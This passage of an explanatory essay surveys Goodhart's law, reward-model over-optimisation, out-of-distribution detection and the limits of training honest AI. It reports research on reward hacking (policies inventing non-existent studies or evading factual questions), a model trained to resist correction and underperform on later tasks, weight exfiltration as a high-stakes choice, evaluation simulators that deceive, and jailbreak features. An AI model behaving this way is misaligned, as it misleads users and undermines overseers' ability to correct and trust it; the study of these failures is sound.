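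The reward favoured whichever role did better on the A questions, regardless of what it did elsewhere. Answers to the B questions got worse after training, so training changed the model's behaviour. The team planted both roles deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens naturally.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post that reports no experiments, suggests training on a wider range of decisions as a safeguard. These would include high-stakes choices, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of its developer's control, since training a chatbot on small tasks may not prepare it for large ones. The post warns that this could backfire. If a system is rewarded for seeking power during most of its training, and a final stage teaches it to say that it is a helpful assistant, the system might conclude, if it reasons well enough, that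 the statement is mistaken.

Another approach is to keep training as conditions change. Barzdukas and colleagues tested a version of this on a model they had built to resist such training, using tasks labelled by year. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on them, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on that year without improving it on 2027.

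## How optimisation carries a proxy beyond its valid range

Developers usually cannot measure what they want directly, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy, and some cases score highly only because the proxy overrates them. The search therefore favours such errors, whereas a change such as nightfall, for a car whose vision system learned from daytime photographs, can happen independently of the system's weak points.

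Suppose a proxy scores 999 in every 1,000 of a chatbot's answers correctly, but the remaining one is bad and scores higher than any good answer. A user who receives a random answer gets a bad one 0.1% of the time. If the chatbot writes 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score, this rises to about 10%. With 5,000 answers, it is over 99%. The proxy's errors are the same in each case, but a larger set of answers is more likely to include a bad one, which then gets the highest score.

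### Extremal Goodhart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind this. Some require a person to interfere with the system or game the measure, but regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection for high scores.

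Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean. A high score is partly merit and partly lucky error, so the items with the best scores are usually worse than their scores suggest. If merit and error are independent and normally distributed, and merit has four times the variance of error, an item that scores 5 points above average has an expected merit only 4 points above average. An item that scores 10 points above average is still a better choice than one that scores 5 above.

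In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, so a higher score can mean a worse result. One form is model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough where people observed it. For example, suppose an answer of x hundred words has quality x − 0.05x², and people have rated only answers of up to 200 words. In that range the second term is at most a tenth of the first, so a reward model might learn that quality is simply x. An optimiser will then keep making the answers longer. Their true quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls back to zero at 2,000, while the predicted quality keeps rising.

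The other form is a change in regime, where the proxy can be exactly right throughout the observed range and wrong beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. No measurement of gentle winds would reveal this fault, just as small swings of a pendulum never show that its string can go slack. Precise ratings of short answers, by contrast, could reveal the x² term.

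*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning. This description applies best to a change in regime. With model insufficiency, the decline can be gradual, so people who keep measuring the goal itself may have time to stop optimising.

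### Measuring over-optimisation

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the chatbot's score from the reward model. Checking whether people prefer the result takes many more comparisons, so researchers had often noticed over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by replacing the people with a model.

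The researchers treated the score from a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these choices. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used two methods: best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score without changing the language model, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

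They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the starting policy. If the optimised policy drops half of the original answers and makes the rest twice as likely, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69.

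The divergence of best-of-n sampling has an exact formula. If a share u of ordinary answers score below a given answer, keeping the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues defined distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence. As d grew, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score closely followed

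R = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain has disappeared at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
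| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d). The gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d. The formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed, regression to the mean would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

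Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should delay the decline. If k rounds of training split the distance d equally and the constants stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. The second round then adds 0.69βd, but the fourth adds only 0.29βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### Why the peak is not a breakdown scale

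With Λ = α/β, the best-of-n curve is αd(1 − d/Λ). The correction is as large as the leading term at d = Λ, much as an effective theory's corrections are at its breakdown scale. In the worked example Λ is 4, so further optimisation stops helping at d = 2.

But Gao and colleagues chose these two terms because they fitted the data. No theory gives the size of the next term, so it can't be compared with the first two. Fitting β also requires gold scores, and a developer who could easily measure true quality would have little need for a proxy.

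The numbers also depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A small change aimed at the reward can affect a policy's behaviour more than a large change unrelated to the reward.

Still, the best-of-n curve fit searches of up to 60,000 answers, even though Gao and colleagues had chosen its form using searches of up to 1,000. They could also predict peak scores for different proxy sizes, because α and β varied smoothly with size. A developer with some gold scores can therefore extrapolate within one set-up, but needs new measurements after changing the reward model's data or the training method.

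### Later tests of the curves

Researchers can now explain the rise in the gold score better than its fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats optimisation as choosing among answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of n such answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and the KL divergence is close to log n when n is large. The gain should therefore grow roughly in proportion to d, the square root of that divergence, as Gao and colleagues found.

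The amount of preference data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't help a policy do better than choosing the best of those. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), which means that ten times as many comparisons justify searching through roughly ten times as many answers.

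They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √log M, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten settings, though log M fitted almost as well. The rule is the closest thing to an advance estimate of the limit because it needs no gold scores. However, p is unknown in practice, and the bound describes where gains must stop rather than where losses begin. In these tests, they also selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

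Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state as a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as n grows, the average quality of the best-of-n answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This cannot hold for every relationship between proxy and quality. Suppose an answer is useful if its proxy score is in the top 0.1%, or if it is in the top 10% but not the top 1%. The chance of choosing a useful answer is 9% with one answer, rises to 73% with the best of 25, falls to 30% with the best of 250, and rises again to 99% with the best of 5,000.

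The theorem holds if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This is often plausible, but it assumes something about high scores that developers may never have seen. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n also needs true ratings for a sample of answers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes similar declines from over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) reuses the formula d(α − β log d), but redefines d as the average margin by which the policy favours preferred answers over rejected ones, and replaces the gold scores with GPT-4's judgements. A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many patterns of rise and fall, so its reuse is weak evidence for a general law.

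The gold score does not always fall by much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, a common way to keep a policy near its starting point. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score continued to rise. Across their main runs, the gold score ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. But 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

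Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, and the gold score did fall further in a trial with a weaker penalty than in trials with stronger ones. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

Behaviour changed a great deal even where the gold score was flat. Wang and colleagues used two proxies that could not check facts. One favoured confident detail, and the other favoured displays of diligence. Policies trained against the first proxy invented details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against the second invented far less, but left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. How far a policy can move before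 quality stops improving therefore doesn't show what will go wrong.

The peak can come earlier in training for larger policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. When the judges reasoned before choosing, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter writer and about step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter writer. Smaller writers peaked near the end of training, around step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect, but they measured divergence instead of steps, so the findings may be compatible.

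A judge's accuracy on existing stories was a poor guide to its value in training. Training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training with a later version that had 82.3%. This was a single comparison, and the gold ratings came from a related model, but the result fits the idea that accuracy on human-written stories is weak evidence of accuracy on the stories an optimiser will find.

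Most of these experiments use a model as the gold standard, so they don't measure any difference between that model's judgements and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this difference as a further source of over-optimisation. If the reward has splintered, there may be no single gold score to measure.

### When over-optimisation is harmless and when it is ruinous

The outcome of very strong optimisation depends on the proxy's rarest and largest errors. A distribution of errors has a light tail if huge errors are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, and a heavy tail if errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases, for example following a power law.

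In this example, each item has a true value between 0 and 1, and its proxy score is that value plus an independent error. To score above 10, a perfect item (value 1) needs an error above 9, while a worthless one (value 0) needs an error above 10. The table shows how many times more likely a perfect item is than a worthless one to pass each threshold. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x²·⁵.

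| Threshold | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

A higher threshold separates good items from bad ones more sharply if the errors follow a bell curve. But if they follow a power law, an error of 10 is nearly as common as an error of 9, so we learn almost nothing about an item from its passing a very high threshold.

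El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how this affects the true value of the selected items. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the average true value of the selected items levels off as the threshold rises, which they call weak Goodhart. With an average error of 1, it levels off at 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random choice. With power-law errors, the average first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, so further optimisation reverses the earlier gain. They call this strong Goodhart. The outcome also depends on how true values are distributed, and a proxy stays reliable if exceptionally high true values are more common than exceptionally large errors.

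A high correlation between proxy and goal in ordinary cases gives little protection against power-law errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting a smaller share than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

The KL penalty can also fail when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose answers with errors above a million, which the starting model would produce once in 10¹⁸ answers. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about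 0.03.

When errors are normally distributed, a policy gains little by occasionally choosing answers with extreme errors. Choosing answers with errors above 1,000 standard deviations once in every thousand answers would raise the average reward by about one standard deviation, but would require a KL divergence of about 500. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that errors in future sources of reward may not be light-tailed.

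Gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails. A likely explanation is that the reassuring result about light tails assumes the error is independent of quality, whereas in extremal Goodhart the two are linked. For example, a reward model may overrate an answer because it is far too long.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimising a proxy can lead to unbounded loss even when its average error is small everywhere. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, but its distribution has a heavier tail where quality is worse. The chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x⁴ for the best outcomes and approaches 1/x³ for the most terrible ones. Terrible outcomes are rare, but at a high enough selection threshold their greater chance of a large error outweighs their rarity, and the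 average quality of the selected outcomes falls without limit as the threshold rises.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study two cases without assuming that quality and error are independent. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, stricter selection keeps raising the average quality of the selected items, whatever the correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors usually accompany low quality, and average quality falls to its minimum of zero as selection becomes stricter.

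In that example, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², selecting for scores above ten times the smallest possible error leaves an average quality of about 1/100, compared with 1 for all items. If that chance falls as 1/x⁴, the average is about 1/10,000. This one constructed example shows that a lighter tail is not always safer.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal has no mathematical expression and so the tail of the proxy's error is unknown. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it.

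The tail of the error distribution is hard to know, since a million ordinary answers are unlikely to include an error that occurs once in a billion. But this ignorance does not make the worst case likely. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest light tails, and the penalised policies that Wang and colleagues trained mostly stopped improving instead of getting much worse. Developers can also collect new human ratings during optimisation and stop when quality begins to fall, although by then they have already passed the limit of the proxy's valid range.

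## Detecting the boundary from the inside

Researchers have looked for warning signals that a system could compute from its own inputs, outputs and activations before anyone checks its answer.

### Unusual, unsure or wrong

A warning signal can measure how unusual an input is, how unsure the model is, or how likely its answer is to be wrong. Only the last bears directly on a regime of validity, and the three can disagree. A stop sign in a snowstorm may look unlike anything in the training set and still be easy to recognise. A model may be unsure which of two labels fits a blurred photograph from its training set. A network that has learned to identify stop signs as red octagons will be confident and wrong about a blank red octagonal board outside a shop.

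Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. The scope changes whenever someone retrains the model, while the training distribution does not depend on the model at all.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the original test photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell as they brightened the images. If half of a system's inputs are originals and half are brightened, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects every brightened one, their accuracy figures imply the following:

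| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors rejected | Share of rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 38% |

When the change is mild, most of the answers this detector discards are correct. However large the change, it accepts all the errors on ordinary photographs. Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unusual images in 54 scenarios. Even when the unusual images showed classes the model had never learned, so every answer to them was wrong, the median detector missed more than 7% of the errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers who want to catch a classifier's errors should test their detectors on those errors, not on changes in the data.

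Detectors of unusual inputs also catch some classification errors, though they aren't designed to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every detector it tested on CIFAR-10 was much better at separating unusual images from correctly classified ordinary ones than from misclassified ordinary ones. False alarms were therefore concentrated on images the classifier got wrong, where a warning is still useful.

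### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They found that it tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or unusual inputs. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.67, and multiplying all three by ten raises it to 0.99995. The outputs of a ReLU network can grow linearly far from the training data, so this score can approach 1 where the training data least supports a confident prediction.

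Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the activations in its last hidden layer. An engineer computes the average feature vector μ_c for each class c and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together within classes. The squared distance of an input x with features h(x) is then

d² = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the data normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Moving 2 units from the mean along the first adds 1 to d², while moving half a unit along the second adds 25.

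To use ensemble disagreement, an engineer trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their predictions. If p̄ is their average prediction and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + disagreement,

where p_m is the prediction of network m. If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" even odds, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one is 99% sure of "cat" and the other is 99% sure of "dog", the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it is disagreement.

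Generative likelihood needs no labels, because the model learns only the probability density p(x) of the inputs, and the detector flags inputs with low density. But an input's density depends on how we describe it. If the sides of a set of squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, every side length in that range has the same density. If we record the areas instead, small squares have the highest density and large ones look more unusual.

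### What a classifier never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores cannot reliably detect a change of distribution. They trained a network to classify cats, trucks and airplanes, which it did with about 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because training had not required it to distinguish them.

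*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) presents a proof that supervised training on data from a single domain produces features with no information about the domain. A network trained only to sort chest X-rays, for example, can do so without encoding that the images are X-rays. The paper proposes screening inputs with a separate representation that keeps domain information.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem a better score could solve, using four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that received labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. On difficult sets, even the oracle had an AUROC below 1, a shortfall they call irreducible error. This error was still more than 5% for a far larger vision model trained on internet-scale data.

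"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle was linear, and Mahalanobis distance is not a linear function of the features, so a non-linear detector could in principle beat the oracle. But no detector could recover a distinction that the features do not contain.

Even where the features did contain the distinction, the usual Mahalanobis distance diluted it with variation from other features. Limiting the distance to the most useful principal components raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a network has 2,048 independent, normally distributed features, and a shift moves one of them by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to d², but d² has a standard deviation of 64 on ordinary inputs, so the AUROC is only about 0.61. With 32 features that include the shifted one, the standard deviation falls to 8 and the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

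Li and colleagues could choose the components only because they had examples of the shift. In one network, the 32 components that helped detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others. An engineer who does not know what will change therefore cannot know which features to watch.

A model's confidence can be low even on familiar inputs. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to separate these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

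Ensembles measure uncertainty about which weights are right, and this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited data the networks would all agree, so the ensemble would flag nothing as out of distribution. This assumes that enough data would determine the network's output on every input. If two concepts are aliased and the ensemble includes networks that learned each one, those networks would keep disagreeing on inputs where the concepts differ, however much training data they had. In practice, though, networks with the same architecture and training algorithm may all learn the same concept.

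When a detector flags inputs that a model assigns low likelihood, a more accurate model can make the detector worse. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model has learned the familiar distribution exactly, the detector flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's distribution is wrongly centred far below 0, the detector flags large positive values and its AUROC rises to 0.92, though it would be 0.08 if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2.

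### Defences and repairs

Zhang and Wischik had already defended a version of the likelihood method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They accept that density alone fails, but argue that the likelihood ratio p(x | other)/p(x) is a principled replacement, where p(x | other) is the density of inputs under some alternative distribution. In the example with two bell curves, the ratio for the correct alternative gives 0.92 without distorting the model of familiar inputs.

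Li and colleagues derive the same ratio from Bayes' rule, so the two sides agree on the formula but disagree about whether anyone can describe the unfamiliar inputs in advance. A detector that assumes these inputs lie around −2 would get the ranking almost exactly backwards if they lay around +2.

Engineers can also supply examples of unusual inputs during training. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled examples of both usual and unusual inputs tend to do better, provided the labels are accurate and the data complete. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that learned keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

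Another version, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad collection of outside data. In tests, this improved detection of most unfamiliar classes. But it also reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of familiar classes, because it lowered the network's confidence on inputs it could otherwise have classified correctly.

Detection can work well on particular tests. *AP-OOD* (2026) achieved a mean AUROC of about 96% at detecting unusual texts for a summarisation model, without training on outliers. According to the paper, it is hard to find outliers representative of those a system will meet in use.

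Detectors sometimes score badly because the test is flawed. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector that had scored 0.326 at recognising memos as unusual among scanned documents. The model had been trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what was normal. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

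The correction did not remove the underlying problem. In 19 settings without this fault, a classifier given labelled examples of the unusual inputs could distinguish them using the model's responses, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without those labels matched it. In the hardest case, posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, such detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, against 0.88 for the labelled classifier. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for signs of contamination and found them in only one, which was already expected to be hard. Faulty tests therefore probably explain few of the disappointing results elsewhere.

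### Signals inside language models

Language models train on so much text that it is often unclear which inputs are out of distribution. To avoid this problem, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that any text with typos was new to it. They then gave it text with typos and looked for signs of the shift in its activations.

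Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. From an activation vector x it computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b) and a reconstruction Dz, where W, b and D are learned. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total feature strength, so most features are zero for any given input. The researchers combined two warning signs in an "energy score":

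F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i).

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its typical value, s. In the second term, p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on one in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength. The score is therefore high when the autoencoder reconstructs an activation badly or uses rare features to represent it.

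When every word contained a typo, the small model used nearly 30% more features than it did on clean text. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of normal text, so a single score often wouldn't show whether a text had typos. For those texts, the energy score was almost uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance or the entropy of the model's predictions, which suggests it measures something they don't.

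Typos also reduced accuracy in ordinary language models. When Suresh and colleagues put a typo in 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active features in the Llama model rose as more words were misspelt. But these results are averages over many questions, so they don't show that the number of active features can be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

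Their study of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, comes closer to predicting failure. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, while unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the features for that correlation. The better evidence is that successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

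The group then trained the Llama model to bring its features on error-filled speech transcripts closer to those on the original text. Its accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But its accuracy on the original text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement may have come from training on the task rather than from correcting the effects of unfamiliar input.

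### Stated domains in chemistry

Chemists face the same technical problem when they use models to predict a substance's properties, but regulators expect the developer to state the model's applicability domain. The OECD framework for such models has separate checks for the model, each prediction, and any result that combines several predictions. A prediction should use correct input, concern a substance inside the domain, be reliable, and suit the purpose.

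In *Applicability domain*, Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) argue that the many ways of defining a domain confuse users and make models almost impossible to compare. They propose assessing confidence separately for the model, the prediction and the decision. This scheme is close to the distinction between an unusual input and a wrong answer, but adds that a reliable prediction may still not be clear enough to act on.

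Leverage, a traditional measure for linear models, equals 1/n + d²/(n − 1), where n is the number of training compounds and d is the new compound's Mahalanobis distance from their average. Like the distance used with neural networks, it therefore cannot account for a property left out of the molecule's description.

Here, by contrast, the developer states the limit beforehand and someone else acts on it. The European Chemicals Agency explains that if two predictions conflict and one is unreliable and outside its model's domain, a company may base its result on the other alone, as long as it justifies the choice. The agency checks the individual predictions as well as the result. A laboratory can often measure the predicted property later and find out whether the domain was right.

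A developer of a narrow medical or industrial classifier could adopt this practice with little change. It is harder for a general-purpose language model, which answers thousands of kinds of questions, because a stated domain needs a defined quantity to predict and a tolerance for error. The model's developer could still state a domain for each important use, such as summarising contracts in English up to a certain length, and treat other uses as untested.

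### What behaviour leaves open

A domain drawn from test results cannot show which of two goals a system is pursuing if every test so far has rewarded both equally. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind about training an AI system to answer honestly about things its developers cannot observe. They define an honest system as one that gives the answer its own model of the world makes most probable, even when that model is mistaken.

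In one example, a system labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer rewards labels that match the engineer's own judgement. The engineer is always right about the code used in training, so an honest system would earn full marks there, and so would an "evaluation simulator", a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge true. Later the system receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest system that has found the bug will call the code incorrect, while an evaluation simulator will call it correct.

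Friedl and colleagues call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment with a set of distributions S is ambiguous between two rewards, U and Ũ, if

for every distribution σ in S, the policies optimal for U are exactly the policies optimal for Ũ.

It is aliasing between goals. The impossibility theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The training reward favours answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
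- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but makes some on at least one other distribution.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that act optimally on all the training distributions, so it could produce any of them.

Training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses an agent that is optimal at agreeing with the evaluator on every distribution. On the training distributions, the evaluator's answers are true, so this agent is also optimal at telling the truth, and an indifferent training method could select it. On a distribution where the evaluator errs, the agent gives false answers.

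A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes gets more reward than correcting them.

The impossibility theorem relies mainly on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, meaning that it might produce any optimal agent. A single dishonest optimal agent is then enough to prove the conclusion. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Real training methods are not indifferent, because they have an inductive bias. If that bias favours honesty, training could reliably produce honest agents. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce an honest agent or a dishonest one.

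It also doesn't rule out better evaluation. If the engineer had a tool that exposed subtle bugs, training could include code on which the two goals require different answers. Friedl and colleagues also leave open whether developers could give feedback based on a system's internal activations. But a truth probe can also end up tracking the prescribed answer if that answer matches the truth in the data used to fit the probe.

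In other respects, the theorem makes the developers' task easier by assuming that they and the system describe the world with the same variables and that every question has a definite answer. If a concept has splintered, there might also be no agreed truth for an honest system to report.

### Acting at a suspected boundary

A system that has received a warning can decline to answer. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measure the result with two numbers. Coverage is the share of ordinary inputs that the system accepts, and

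risk = (accepted ordinary inputs it gets wrong + accepted out-of-distribution inputs) / (all accepted inputs).

Suppose a classifier receives 900 ordinary inputs, of which it gets 90 wrong, and 100 inputs from classes it never learned. If it answers everything, its risk is 190/1,000, or 19%. If a warning signal leads it to accept only 720 ordinary inputs, 30 of which it gets wrong, and 20 unfamiliar ones, its risk falls to 50/740, or about 7%. Its coverage of ordinary inputs falls to 80%, and it withholds 120 answers that would have been correct.

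The paper recommends using one score for unusual inputs and another for probable errors, each with its own threshold. In its tests, using two scores rather than one helped substantially when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. Abstaining therefore works least well on inputs that resemble the training data, such as dogs shown to a classifier trained on cats. Abstaining can also be dangerous, for example if a self-driving car stops steering on a motorway.

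Asking a person preserves more of the system's usefulness but uses human attention. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is out of distribution, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will send people about 50,900 questions a day. Only 950 of them, or 1.9%, will be about out-of-distribution requests. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop reading carefully.

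A system can ask people fewer questions by asking only when its candidate goals recommend different actions. Armstrong would use splintering as a warning sign in this way. The answers also need to be reliable. A person can easily say whether the goal of a game is to reach the coin or the right-hand wall, but an engineer who overlooks a subtle bug will confirm the wrong label, and people with no settled view may give whichever answer the question suggests.

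When nobody is available to ask, a system can choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If C is the set of rewards compatible with its training, it picks the action a that maximises

min over R in C of R(a).

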